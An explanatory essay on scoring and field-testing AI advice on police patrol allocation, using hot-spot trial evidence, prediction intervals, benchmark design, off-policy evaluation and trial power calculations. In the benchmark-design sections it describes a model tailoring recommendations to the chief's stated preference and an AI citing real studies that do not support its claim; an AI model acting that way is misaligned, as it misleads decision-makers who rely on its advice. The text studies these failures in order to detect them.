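The AI system proposes frequent stops in 20 cells and makes no prediction about trust. If the chief asked, the system might answer that experiments have found no harm from hot spots policing. The chief should reject that answer even if every study it cites is real, because the evidence comes from visible patrol, problem solving and mild enforcement, and the proposed plan consists mainly of stops.

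To judge how the plan would affect trust, the chief needs to know how much police time each place would get compared with now, and for how long. The plan also has to specify how many stops officers would make, on what grounds, and what they should do the rest of the time. Two plans that send officers to the same places could have opposite effects on trust if officers talk to shopkeepers under one and search teenagers under the other. The plan should also cover training and supervision, because the trial in Tucson, Cambridge and Houston found differences between officers doing similar work.

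The prediction about trust needs a specific opinion, group of people and date. "Trust will not fall" could refer to homeowners' satisfaction next month or to young men's belief in police authority next year. The chief has set a limit of five percentage points, but it can only be applied to a fixed question, such as whether residents agree that police in their area treat people fairly.

A five-point limit also needs a large survey. If 60% of people agree with the statement and the plan has no effect, the chief would need about 3,000 people in each group, both before and after, to have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point fall relative to similar areas. That is 12,000 interviews in all. If the cells are 150 metres square, all 20 cover only 0.45 square kilometres. Even at 10,000 residents per square kilometre, they would have about 4,500 residents, including children, and perhaps a third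 of the adults would answer, well short of the 3,000 needed.

Interviewing the same people twice and combining several questions into a scale would reduce the number of respondents needed. So would surveying a wider area, though any harm in the cells would then be averaged with results from outside them. The chief could also measure police contact more directly by having observers score a random sample of encounters. Everyone whom officers stop, including people under 18 and visitors, could be offered a short confidential survey run by someone outside the police. There would be no earlier answers for comparison and many people would refuse, but the answers would come from the people with the most reason to lose trust.

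## Scoring AI advice against the experimental evidence

The chief in the invented case wants to know how good the AI system's plan is before sending out any officers. Scoring the plan requires a reference answer, which is the judgement the experimental evidence supports on a patrol question and how uncertain that judgement is. For most patrol questions the reference answer is a wide range, and for some it is that nobody has tested the idea.

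### Building a reference answer

An analyst first looks for trials that match the question on four features: the size of the places, what officers do there, the dosage and the outcome. The AI system proposes frequent stops in 20 small cells, with about two officer-hours a day in each, and the chief's goal is less serious violence. No published trial appears to match on all four features, so the analyst has to relax some of them and state which. If the analyst ignores the activity, the dosage and the type of crime, the 32 randomised tests that Braga and Weisburd combined can be used. Crime in those tests fell by about 11% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 15%.

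That interval describes the average across all the test sites, but the chief has only one city. Researchers could know the average height of adults to the nearest millimetre and still have little idea how tall the next person through the door will be. The range for a new city, which statisticians call a prediction interval, has to allow for real differences between places:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

M is the average effect, expressed as the logarithm of the relative incidence rate ratio, and SE is its standard error. τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across places. The multiplier t depends on the number of tests and is about 2.04 for 32 tests.

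For the randomised tests, M is −0.112 and SE is 0.024. About 56% of the variation between their results reflects real differences rather than chance, and τ², estimated from the individual results, is about 0.0067. The square root is √(0.0067 + 0.0006), or 0.085, and multiplying it by 2.04 gives 0.174. The range is therefore −0.286 to 0.062. Converted back to ratios, this is 0.75 to 1.06, or anything from a 25% fall in crime to a 6% rise.

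On these figures, extra police attention has about a 90% chance of reducing crime at a new city's hot spots and about a 10% chance of reducing it by more than 20%. Both numbers assume the new city resembles those in the trials and that true effects follow a bell curve. Running many more trials of the same kind would hardly narrow the range. Even if researchers knew the average effect exactly, the range would still run from a 24% fall in crime to a 5% rise, because nearly all of its width comes from τ. To narrow it, they would have to learn why patrol works better in some places than in others.

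Using only the tests that match more closely usually leaves too few. Only five of the 32 tests counted violent crime alone, and four of those took place in Philadelphia. Their results ranged from a 42% fall to a 15% rise. Applied to these five, the same method gives an average fall of about 20% and a range for a new city from a 59% fall to a 59% rise. Keeping only the tests of foot patrol leaves two, and the formula requires at least three.

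The estimated chance of meeting the chief's target also depends on which trials are used. If the 20 cells contain 30% of the city's serious violence, patrol would have to reduce it there by a third to cut the city's total by 10%. Based on the 32 tests, the chance of that is well below 1%, while based on the five violence tests it is about 22%. An analyst should report both figures. The target is unlikely to be met on either estimate, so the reference answer can be firm about that.

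| Question | Reference answer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| What would extra police attention do to crime in the cells? | About 11% less; range from 25% less to 6% more | Effects after the first year |
| What would it do to violence there? | Probably less, by an unknown amount | Tests outside Philadelphia |
| Would serious violence in the city fall by 10%? | Unlikely from this patrol alone | Effects across a whole city |
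| What would a little more visible patrol do to trust? | Little lasting change | Young people and visitors |
| What would frequent stops do to trust? | Probable harm among those stopped | Randomised evidence on its size |

The last column matters for scoring because an AI system should lose marks for giving a confident number where no trial exists, even if the number seems reasonable.

### When rating systems disagree

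Using ready-made ratings would take less work than building such answers. Two American systems, CrimeSolutions and the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's Evidence-Based Policing Matrix, have rated the Los Angeles and Philadelphia trials of forecasting software.

| Trial | CrimeSolutions | Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Promising | Very rigorous; effective |
| Philadelphia | Ineffective; some significant falls and rises | Rigorous; no significant reduction |

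Both systems rate the Los Angeles trial favorably, but neither rating shows whether the algorithm beat the analysts, which is what a buyer would want to know. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy codes a result as effective if it is statistically significant, and the trial earned a good rating because it found one significant result for the days when the algorithm was used.

The grades for rigour differ because the grading rules differ. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy reserves its top grade for trials that analyse the same units they randomise. The Los Angeles trial met this requirement by randomising and analysing days. The Philadelphia trial randomised whole districts but relied heavily on results from small cells, which probably explains its lower grade. By the same rule, the Indianapolis trial shouldn't have received the top grade.

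CrimeSolutions' *How We Rated Programs Prior to 2025* assigns a "Promising" rating to a well-designed study that has some limitations and shows a significant benefit. It excludes comparative-effectiveness studies, which compare one treatment with another. The Los Angeles experiment compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, so it arguably shouldn't have a rating unless the analysts' maps count as normal practice.

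Philadelphia is the harder case. CrimeSolutions treats the trial as three studies, one for each kind of patrol, although all three share the same five control districts. It lists a 46% fall in property crime with marked cars and rises in violence of 56% and 24% as statistically significant. The published paper reports a 31% fall in property crime, and none of the three changes is significant by its confidence intervals. Under the old rules, "Ineffective" covered both programmes that had no effect and programmes that did harm, so readers can't tell from the label alone which the reviewers meant.

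The researchers who ran the trial are more positive than either system. Ratcliffe concludes that marked cars appeared to reduce some property crime, while accepting that the statistics can't establish it. In *Was the pope to blame?*, Taylor and Ratcliffe (2020) found that the shortage of statistical power in such small-area trials is harder to fix than researchers had thought. With so few crimes to count, the data can't settle a disagreement between a reader who sees a promising fall and one who sees no effect.

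Summaries also contain factual errors. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy lists 177 control days for one Los Angeles division instead of 117. CrimeSolutions reports that every thousand minutes of patrol reduced crime by 7.4%, but that figure was the estimated effect of average patrol levels. An AI system that looked up either page could repeat the error and cite a real source for it.

According to *How We Rate Programs*, CrimeSolutions has since 2025 rated each outcome separately and included a category for negative effects. That would suit Philadelphia much better, but the page has a notice that nobody is updating it. Wheeler (2025) reports in *I scraped the Crime solutions site* that the government had cut the programme's funding. He put a copy of its roughly 800 ratings online in case the site disappeared.

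Ratings are useful for finding trials, but the reference answer should come from the original paper. An analyst should record the effect and its interval and note the date, and a second person should do the same independently. If the two disagree, the test should accept both readings or drop the question.

### Scoring the invented case

A simple scheme gives each of the five parts of a recommendation two points if it is specific and the evidence supports it, one if the support is partial, and none if it is missing or conflicts with the goal.

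| Part | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 1 | Small, busy places are a sound choice, but the system ranked them by all recorded crime |
| Time | 0 | Missing |
| Dosage | 0 | Missing; the 40 hours are the chief's budget |
| Activity | 0 | Frequent stops would probably break the chief's limit |
| Expected result | 0 | Missing |

The advice scores one of two points on place because crime is concentrated in certain areas and ranking by expected crime worked reasonably well in Pittsburgh. It would score the second point if the system had counted serious violence over the past year, since a cell with a lot of shoplifting can rank above one with regular stabbings.

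Time is easy to fix with the force's own records. For dosage, the system could have proposed seven 15-minute visits a day to each cell, as in Medellín, which would fit within the 40 hours if officers work alone. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy lists a 2017 trial by Williams and Coupe in which 15-minute patrols were associated with significantly less crime than 5-minute ones. This trial supports longer visits better than the Koper curve does, but it doesn't show that 15 minutes is the best length.

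The score for activity is the most debatable. Frequent stops might well reduce violence, but the type of stop seems to matter. The same list includes a 2016 study by MacDonald and colleagues in which stops at hot spots reduced crime when officers had probable cause, a fairly demanding legal standard, but not when they acted on general suspicion. The AI system proposed "frequent" stops without giving grounds for them, and the chief had already capped their number.

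The plan gets one point out of ten, but points are useful only for comparing plans that stay within the limits. A plan could earn eight points, with full marks for place, time, dosage and expected result, and the chief would still have to reject it if it broke the limit on stops.

A good answer would recommend sending officers to the cells with the most serious violence, at the hours when it usually happens, for seven short visits a day and with no more stops than last year. It would predict a fall of about 11% in those cells, give the wide range that applies to a new city, and warn the chief that this patrol alone is unlikely to cut the city's total by 10%. That warning deserves full marks even if the chief doesn't welcome it.

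### Designing a test for language models

One plan is weak evidence about the system that wrote it, because a language model can answer the same question differently when asked again. A proper test needs many questions, each asked several times.

Some questions should come in pairs that differ only in the stated goal. One pair could use the station and the market from earlier. The market has more recorded offences, but the station has more harm on the Cambridge index. If both questions specify that patrol costs the same and prevents the same share of every type of crime in each area, the right choice is the market when the goal is fewer offences and the station when the goal is a lower Cambridge score. A model that always picks the station gets half of the questions right but never both in a pair, while random guessing gets both right in a quarter of pairs on average. Other pairs could add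 or remove a limit on stops.

Famous trials make poor test questions because their results are probably in the model's training data. Trials published after the training data end are safer, provided web search is switched off, though a preprint or press release may have revealed the result a year earlier. Results that a police force has not yet released would be better still.

For each new trial, the model would receive a description of the places, the patrols and the outcome measure, then predict the change in crime with a 95% interval. Scoring only the direction of the change would be too lenient, because results favoured the treated places in 45 of the 60 tests that Braga and Weisburd analysed. A model that always predicted less crime would be right in 75% of those tests.

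A standard way to score an interval is:

score = width + (2 ÷ α) × miss

The miss is the distance by which the result falls outside the interval, and α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Lower scores are better, so the rule favors narrow intervals but heavily penalizes those that miss the result. Suppose two models predict a 10% fall in crime. Model A's interval runs from a 12% fall to an 8% fall, and Model B's from a 25% fall to a 6% rise. If crime falls by 10%, A scores 4 and B scores 31. If crime doesn't change, B still scores 31, but A scores 4 + 40 × 8 = 324.

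A calibrated model's 95% intervals contain the trial result about 95% of the time. These intervals have to be wider than the range for the true effect in a new city, because a trial's result also includes chance variation in its crime counts. For a trial as large as Philadelphia's 2009 foot patrol experiment, the range widens to between a 34% fall and a 21% rise. Every model should also have to beat a baseline that always predicts the average effect, with a range calculated the same way. A model that can't beat this baseline may correctly predict that patrol usually helps, but it can't predict where or when.

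Twenty new trials would allow only a rough check of calibration. If a model's 95% intervals were well calibrated, four or more of the 20 results would fall outside them less than 2% of the time, so four misses would be good evidence of overconfidence. But a model whose intervals contained only 80% of results would still pass 41% of the time, with three or fewer misses. The Campbell review found only 27 randomised studies in total, so collecting 20 new ones could take many years. Until then, testers could add trials of street lighting, cameras and other place-based measures, if they report those results separately.

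A checker should next confirm that each study the model cites exists, contains the number quoted, and supports the claim. If a model defended frequent stops by saying that hot spot trials found "no harm to trust," it would be citing real studies that don't support its argument.

In January 2026 the chief of Britain's West Midlands Police apologised for an AI error that the force had used to justify a ban on fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv, according to a *Guardian* report cited by Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues in *Don't Let AI Do the Policing*. The ban didn't concern patrol allocation, and one case can't show how common such errors are. But it does show that approval by a senior officer doesn't reliably catch them, so a test should count false statements in AI advice before it reaches anyone.

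A model may also agree with whatever the person asking seems to prefer. To detect this, a tester can ask the same question three times: once neutrally, once adding that the chief prefers the station, and once adding that the chief prefers the market. The recommendation should stay the same. A fourth version should add a relevant fact, because a model that always gave the same recommendation would pass the first three. For example, the tester could add that eight of the station's twelve robberies happened elsewhere. The station's Cambridge score would then drop from 4,760 to 1,840, below the market's 2,220, so the recommendation should change.

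### How well models predict experiments

Nobody appears to have run this test on patrol trials, but researchers have run similar tests on other social experiments. A 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict the direction and relative size of effects across many experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) summarises this result and a similar one for field experiments in economics, where models were weak on gender, ethnicity and social norms. These weaknesses matter when the advice concerns police stops.

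Training a model on past experiments helps it predict how people will respond in new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments and used them to train a fairly small model. On studies that were not in the training data, its predictions matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before the training, and 13% better than GPT-4o's predictions did.

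However, a model can match people's answers without accurately predicting what an intervention changes. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes that argument in its title, and *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) supports it by checking models against field experiments in Sweden and rural Ghana, both of which encouraged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Some models missed the actual vaccination rates by up to 75 percentage points, and their predicted effects varied erratically in size and direction. Models trained on quantitative data could reproduce the outcomes but didn't learn how the interventions affected those outcomes.

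AI models have probably matched the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about future events, according to a report cited in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because most future events can be predicted without estimating what would have happened otherwise. Choosing a patrol plan requires that estimate, which a crime forecast doesn't provide.

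Patrol trials may also be harder to predict than the experiments that models have done well on. In many of those experiments, people read something and answer questions, which resembles what a language model does. The result of a patrol trial depends on whether officers turn up, what they do there, how offenders react and how the police record it. Good results on survey experiments are a reason to run the patrol test, but they don't replace it.

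### Existing tests of language models in policing

Police Action Scenarios is the closest thing to a general test for police AI. In *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making*, Lee, Kim and Kim (2026) divided 1,602 official manuals from the Korean National Police Agency into 8,348 usable entries and wrote 75 questions with answers taken from those entries. The questions imitate an officer thinking through possible incidents before a shift. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude answered without access to the manuals. Language models and police experts then graded these answers and those from the manuals on a five-point scale.

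| Quality | Manual's answer | GPT-4 | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.88 | 2.69 | 3.06 | 2.83 |
| Factual accuracy | 4.15 | 2.60 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Handling of numbers | 3.69 | 2.12 | 2.51 | 2.30 |
| Readability | 3.80 | 3.59 | 3.84 | 3.57 |

The models wrote about as readably as the manuals but were much less accurate, so an officer couldn't judge the content by how readable it was. They handled numbers even worse, which would matter for advice about dosage and expected results. But GPT-4 is several generations old, and current systems might do far better, especially if given the manuals.

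The automated graders saw the manual's answer beside the one they were grading, which may have led them to favour answers that resembled it. On the five qualities that Lee and colleagues finally selected, the automated grades correlated with the experts' grades at only 0.32 to 0.56.

The larger problem for patrol is that the benchmark has no category for patrol allocation. Of its 75 questions, 51 concern investigation and two concern crime prevention. It also doesn't test whether a model changes its advice to suit the user's preferences. Since the manuals supply the right answers, a model could get full marks for recommending a procedure that has no effect on crime.

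British work has concentrated on tasks other than patrol allocation. In November 2025 the PROBabLE Futures research project, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office held a workshop on evaluating language models for policing. Ogbonna and colleagues report that participants tested four uses: translating a suspect's audio file, transcribing a victim's interview, summarising body-camera video, and summarising case files for an officer taking over an investigation.

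Participants agreed that human experts should be the baseline for judging the models, but warned that a single accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter. One noted that a transcript could be 95% accurate and still omit a confession. The same applies to patrol advice, where a wrong limit on stops matters more than a misspelt street name. Participants who tested video summaries preferred time-stamped bullet points to polished prose, because readers infer a story from prose. For the same reason, it would probably help a chief to ask an AI system for the five parts of its advice in a table, with a source beside each.

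The largest of these datasets, used in Abrams and Choi's *Prose and Cons*, covers the legality of 41,332 pedestrian stops that police in a large American city made between 2014 and 2024. Plaintiffs' lawyers in a lawsuit had read the officer's account of each stop and decided whether it met the legal standard of reasonable suspicion. A language model trained on these decisions agreed with the lawyers on 88% of stops, and on 95% of the three-quarters of stops where it was most confident.

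The model's 88% score on stops looks less impressive given that a program that called every stop lawful would score 80.3%, the share the lawyers found lawful. The model still makes almost 40% fewer mistakes than that program would. On frisks, in which officers pat someone down for weapons, the model agreed with the lawyers 76.9% of the time, compared with 73.6% for a program that called every frisk lawful.

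Human disagreement limits how high any score can go. Lawyers for both sides had assessed 1,311 stops and agreed on 87% of them. Abrams and Choi suggest that the model may be near the limit for such a subjective task, though they note that opposing lawyers have reasons to disagree. Legal judgement is a sensible source of right answers here because reasonable suspicion is a legal standard that no experiment could measure, but a lawful stop can still have no effect on violence.

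### Expert opinion or trial results

Expert opinion is an appealing standard for patrol advice because experts can quickly answer any question, including the many that no trial covers. They may also know that a street is closed for roadworks, or that a bar with a bad record has just changed hands. Participants at the British workshop stressed this sort of local knowledge.

Experts have a mixed record of judging what patrol achieves. Many criminologists wrote off patrol after the Kansas City experiment, but hot spot trials later suggested otherwise, and the Los Angeles analysts forecast crime less well than the algorithm. Experts can also disagree about what the evidence contains. Abrams and Choi write that no study has confirmed the deterrent effect of stop and frisk, while the review by Petersen and colleagues reports less crime where police made more stops. Most of the studies in that review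 weren't randomised, so the dispute may be over what counts as confirmation, but an AI system could cite either side and some experts would agree with it.

If experts supply the answer key for a test, a model can gain marks by repeating their mistakes. A model that correctly predicted a trial result the experts didn't expect would lose marks. Scoring against trial results avoids this problem because crime counts don't depend on anyone's expectations, although they do depend on what people report and officers record.

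Trial results leave most questions about patrol allocation open. The range of plausible effects in a new city is so wide that many bad predictions fall within it. A test based only on trial results could not assess advice for a Friday night in one town or check whether that advice is legal. Trials also cannot determine how many police stops are justified to prevent one robbery.

The best standard for scoring the advice depends on which part is being scored. Scorers should check claims about effects on crime and trust against the full range of trial results. Lawyers should judge whether the activity is lawful, and local officers should judge whether the plan is practical. The police chief decides the goal and the limits. Where no trial exists, a panel of experts can give a provisional answer, as long as scorers report those questions separately and give credit when a model's answer notes the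 lack of evidence.

Criminologists and patrol sergeants could also take the same prediction test as the language models, by forecasting the results of trials not yet published. Comparing the scores would show whose opinion deserves the most weight when there is no trial to consult.

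## Testing AI patrol advice in the field

Published trials show the usual effects of patrol, but the chief in the invented case needs to know whether this AI system's advice works in this city. A force can find out in stages, starting with tests that don't change where any officer goes.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay on past data | How the plan would have done, if the force sometimes made the same choices | The effect of choices the force never made |
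| Simulation | Whether officers could carry out the plan | How much crime patrol prevents |
| Silent test | Whether forecasts are accurate and plans stay within the limits | The effect of patrol |
| Randomised trial | The effect on crime, stops and arrests | Small effects, or effects after the trial ends |
| Monitoring after adoption | Whether results change over time | Why they change, unless some patrols stay random |

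### Replaying the plan on past data

A replay uses past occasions when the force happened to do what the AI system would have recommended. Suppose the force has one spare patrol each night. To stay unpredictable, it draws lots to send the patrol to either the station or the market, with an 80% chance of the station. Its records cover 150 nights.

| Night | Patrol sent to | Nights | Assaults in both areas |
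|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Station | 80 | 80 |
| Quiet | Market | 20 | 24 |
| Busy | Station | 40 | 160 |
| Busy | Market | 10 | 30 |

The AI system would have chosen the station on quiet nights and the market on busy ones. The force did the same on 90 nights, which averaged 1.22 assaults, but this figure is too low because most of those nights were quiet. The inverse-probability estimator corrects for this by weighting each outcome by one over the chance of the choice that the force made:

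V = (1 ÷ N) × Σ m_i Y_i ÷ p_i

Here N is the number of nights, Y_i is the number of assaults on night i, and p_i is the probability of the choice made that night. m_i is 1 if that choice matches the AI system's and 0 if it doesn't. Each assault on a quiet night at the station counts 1.25 times, and each assault on a busy night at the market counts five times. V is (80 × 1.25 + 30 × 5) ÷ 150, or 1.67 assaults a night. The force's actual average was 1.96, so there would have been about 15% fewer assaults under the AI system's plan.

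This result depends heavily on the ten busy nights at the market. A single brawl with five victims on one of them would nearly halve the plan's advantage. *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (2026), which evaluates an algorithm for assigning refugees to locations, reduces this problem by pooling locations that had less than a 1% chance of being chosen. An analyst could pool rarely patrolled cells in the same way, but the pooled result would no longer describe any single cell.

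The method fails where the force never tried the recommended option. If the patrol had always gone to the station on busy nights, the formula would give 100 ÷ 150, or 0.67 assaults a night, and the plan would appear to cut assaults by two-thirds. The estimate would leave out the 1.0 that the busy nights would have contributed. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) gives the general rule that the error equals the expected outcome of the untried options. If no past choice matches the plan, the estimate is zero (*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2026), which would look like a perfect result for a plan meant to reduce assaults.

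Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N avoids the false zero, but it gives an estimate of 1.0 assault a night that applies only to quiet nights. An analyst should therefore start by counting how many of the patrol allocations the AI system recommended had any chance of being chosen by the force.

Few forces choose patrol locations at random. If officers always go to the 20 top-ranked cells, every other cell has zero probability of being patrolled. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) notes that such fixed rules leave the standard estimator undefined. If a sergeant decides by judgement, an analyst can estimate the probabilities from past choices, but the sergeant may have chosen a cell because of a rumour that never reached the records. The estimate would then mix the effect of the patrol with the effect of whatever the rumour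 was about.

If patrol on one street also affects crime on the next, for example by displacing it, the analyst has to match the whole map of patrols rather than a single street. There are more than 500 quintillion ways to choose 20 cells to patrol from 100, so the AI system's exact map will almost never appear in the records. In *Causal inference for spatiotemporal point processes in the presence of outcome spillover*, Kresin, Clark and colleagues (2026) fill such gaps with a model of how events trigger one another, which they apply to earthquakes in Oklahoma. An analyst could do the same with crime, but the estimate for any untried map would depend on the model being right.

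Past records are more useful when police didn't choose places in response to crime. Carvalho and Guerra (2025), in *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, studied 3,423 police roadblocks in Fortaleza, Brazil, in 2012 and 2013. Commanders moved the roadblocks to surprise drivers and enforce traffic law. Violent crime nearby was 35% lower during a roadblock, and they found no displacement within 1.5 kilometres. The comparison is fairly convincing, although it depends on the commanders' choice of streets being unrelated to expected violence.

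A force can also assign some patrols at random now to help it later estimate, from its records, how well AI advice would have worked. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* derives a minimum probability above which trying an option is sure to make such an estimate more accurate. A force would therefore probably learn more by trying a few alternatives often than by trying hundreds once each.

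### Simulating the plan

A simulation can test a plan that no force has tried. Chenevoy (2022), in *Determining optimal police patrol deployments*, built a model of Detroit in which simulated officers patrol and answer calls, travelling along the real street network. A search program then looked for deployments with faster responses and higher "deterrence" scores. Chenevoy could compare the simulated travel times with Detroit's records, but could not check the deterrence scores the same way because no city has a record of the crimes that patrols deterred.

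The Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues has the same gap. It assumed that patrol prevents no crime, so it can't rank plans by prevention. It still shows that a short test may favour the wrong tool. PredPol's algorithm led patrols to the largest share of crimes on the first day in four of the eight settings, but by day 300 the map based on at least a year of data was best in six.

*CrimeMind* (2025) uses language models to play the people in a simulated city. To imitate a policing plan in Dallas, it sent simulated police to high-crime areas and removed the ten most active offenders at each step. Its hit rate for Dallas's real hot spots in 2021–2024 then rose from 0.46 to 0.50. This modest improvement in predicting where crime happened doesn't show that the plan prevented any crime.

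The chief could use a simulation to check whether officers can make seven visits a day to each cell and still answer emergency calls. But any fall in violence it predicted would mostly reflect the programmer's assumptions about deterrence.

### Running a silent test

In a silent test, the AI system would write a plan before every shift for several months, and nobody would act on it. The chief could check whether violence happens in the chosen cells, how often the plan breaks the limit on stops, and whether the system gives different answers to the same question. The test would also show how many crimes occur in those cells under current patrols, which the chief needs to decide how long a trial should last.

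A drop in an algorithm's accuracy after patrols begin does not prove that the patrols prevented crime. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the algorithm's hit rate was 4.7% (46 of 986 crimes) in the silent test and 3.9% (38 of 981) when officers patrolled its cells. Mohler and colleagues expected patrol to lower the rate, but a gap this small could easily be chance.

### Choosing what to randomise

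To test the AI system's advice, the police force has to choose at random between the system's patrol plan and its own, with the same number of officer-hours for each. It can randomise by day, street segment or whole district. If the force only added patrol to the cells the system recommended, it would be testing extra patrol, which might work at almost any hot spot.

| Randomised | Carry-over | Displacement | Officers' awareness |
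|---|---|---|---|
| Days | Serious: one day's patrol may affect the next | Measurable if the force counts crime across the whole area | Low, if both plans look alike |
| Street segments | Small, because each street keeps its treatment | Serious: crime may move to control streets | High: officers know which streets get extra visits |
| Districts | Small | Mostly stays within the district | High: the whole district knows its method |

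Carry-over is the effect a patrol has after officers leave. Bland, Leggetter and colleagues (2021) tested daily switching in Bedfordshire, England. Each day for 90 days, they randomly chose seven of 21 high-crime areas for a 15-minute foot patrol. Harm from serious violence was 44% lower on patrol days, according to the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Neighborhood*. This effect is surprisingly large for a 15-minute patrol in areas averaging two kilometres by two.

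According to the summary, patrols had no after-effects lasting several days, yet the largest reductions came after three consecutive days of patrol, which suggests that earlier patrols still mattered. *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence* (Barnes, Williams and colleagues) reports a similar trial that reshuffled 15 hot spots daily for 248 days and found that deterrence lasted four days after the last patrol. If that is typical, about 80% of Bedfordshire's control days would have come while an earlier patrol still deterred crime, and the trial would have understated the benefit. If offenders merely postpone crimes until officers leave, the trial would have overstated it. In Fortaleza, violent crime rose by 6% just after a roadblock ended, then fell below normal two to three days later.

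Longer blocks reduce carry-over. Fitzpatrick and colleagues switched patrols between the halves of each Pittsburgh police zone every week, and left out cells on the border between treated and control areas. They assumed that deterrence fades within an hour or two. If it lasts four days, it could affect more than half of each control week at chronic hot spots. Discarding the first four days after each switch would solve this, but it would leave only three days of data from a one-week block, compared with ten from a two-week block.

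Randomising streets avoids switching but puts treated and control streets side by side. Police in Bogotá increased patrol on only 756 of 136,984 street segments, but *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) notes that every segment could have been affected. Randomising districts keeps more of the displaced crime within each unit, but a city has few districts and their commanders may work differently, as happened in Shreveport.

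The Los Angeles trial was the best at keeping officers from knowing which plan they were following, because they couldn't tell its two kinds of map apart. Officers could recognise a language model's style, so its advice would need more disguise than the maps did. The force should put both plans into the same short form, with only the place, time, length of visit and task. Two-week blocks within matched halves of the city seem the best compromise for the chief.

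### How many crimes a trial needs

The size of a trial depends on how many crimes it counts. Wheeler (2024), in *poisson designs and minimum detectable effects*, gives the standard error of the logarithm of the rate ratio as √(1/control + 1/treated), using the two crime counts. Suppose the groups are equal in size and patrol multiplies crime by R. If the control group has C crimes, the treated group has about RC. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect with a 5% two-sided test, ln R has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero. Solving for C gives:

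C = (1 + 1/R) × (2.8 ÷ ln R)²

| Fall in crime | Crimes needed in the control group |
|---|---|
| 30% | 150 |
| 20% | 354 |
| 16% | 565 |
| 10% | 1,500 |
| 5% | 6,100 |
| 3% | 17,200 |

These figures are minimums because the calculation assumes that crime counts vary only by chance. If the variance is twice as large, the trial needs twice as many crimes. Wheeler's own shortcut gives only about 166 crimes per group to detect a 20% fall, because it sets the effect at two standard errors from zero instead of 2.8. A trial of that size would miss a real 20% fall about half the time.

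Splitting the data into smaller counts doesn't make the estimate more precise. Wheeler simulated 20 periods of crime and got exactly the same standard error from 40 separate counts as from two totals. Comparing the new plan with a fixed past period also limits how small a fall the force can detect. If last year had 100 crimes, the force could never reliably detect a fall smaller than about 24%, however long it followed the new plan.

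Suppose the chief's city has 450 serious violent crimes a year, with 30% of them in the 20 cells. If half of the weeks are controls, about 68 of the crimes in those cells would happen in control weeks each year. Detecting an 11% fall, the average for hot spot trials, requires about 1,230 crimes in control weeks, so the trial would last about 18 years. A one-year trial could reliably detect only falls of about 43% or more.

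Comparing two sensible plans is even harder because they will share most of their cells, so their total effects may differ by a few per cent at most. The chief could run a joint trial with other forces or measure a more common outcome, such as emergency calls about violence. The joint trial seems better, because patrol can change the number of calls without changing the amount of violence.

### Why tiny cells defeat a trial

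Philadelphia's trial of forecasting software shows how small the counts in a field test can be, even over hundreds of days. *Policing Predicted Crime Areas* (Ratcliffe and Taylor, 2025) reports that the property crime phase had 450 district-days in each group. The three forecast cells had a property crime on 3.3% of control days (about 15 days) and 1.3% of days with marked cars (about six), a 60% fall.

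Taylor and Ratcliffe asked what would have given the trial enough statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect of that size. In one thought experiment, Pope Francis did not visit Philadelphia in September 2015, so police could continue the trial for another 90 days. They calculated power with a standard formula and by repeatedly simulating trials with the real data.

| Change to the trial | Power, standard formula | Power, simulated trials |
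|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 25% |
| Twice as many days | 14% | 24% |
| 15 districts with marked cars instead of five | 24% | 36% |
| A city as large as London, with 23 districts per group | 32% | 63% |
| Patrol areas five times as large | 36% | Over 99% |
| Patrol areas 10 times as large | 63% | Over 99% |
| Patrol areas 15 times as large | 85% | Over 99% |

Researchers usually aim for 80% statistical power. Using larger areas was the only change that reached this level by itself, because larger areas contain more crime. Taylor and Ratcliffe conclude that trials of predictive policing should stop using such tiny cells.

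The calculation for a longer trial is probably too pessimistic. The simulation copied the first 90 days, so it repeated each district's chance variation. Real extra days would have averaged out some of that variation. The analysis also used one-sided tests, which make every design look more powerful than two-sided tests would.

The results for larger areas are also too optimistic because of two assumptions. The first is that crime rises in proportion to area, although the software had already picked the cells with the most forecast crime. The second is that a single car would still reduce crime by 60% across 15 times as much land. The conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the second assumption, because in the simulated trials a 35% reduction was enough at five times the size.

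Patrol advice is harder to test in small cities. *The problem is not just sample size* shows with data from a hot spots trial that random fluctuations around low crime counts can hide real differences. Taylor and Ratcliffe report that this trial, with over 100 streets, had less than a 10% chance of detecting one fewer call per street.

Larger patrol areas also expose more people to police attention, as Taylor and Ratcliffe warn, so a force shouldn't enlarge them just to get a statistically significant result. It can keep the patrol areas small and count crime over a wider area, but that will dilute any effect.

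### What to record

A trial without good records can't distinguish bad advice from advice that nobody followed.

| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The request, the data supplied, the software version and the full reply, saved before the shift | Prevents anyone from improving the advice afterwards |
| Whether officers followed the advice, and if not, why | Separates poor advice from poor delivery |
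| Minutes on site, at control places too | Shows the real difference in dosage |
| Stops, searches and arrests, with the grounds for each | Checks the limits on policing |
| Crime in surrounding areas | Detects displacement and diffusion |
| An outcome that patrol officers don't record, such as hospital assault injuries | Checks whether police records have changed |

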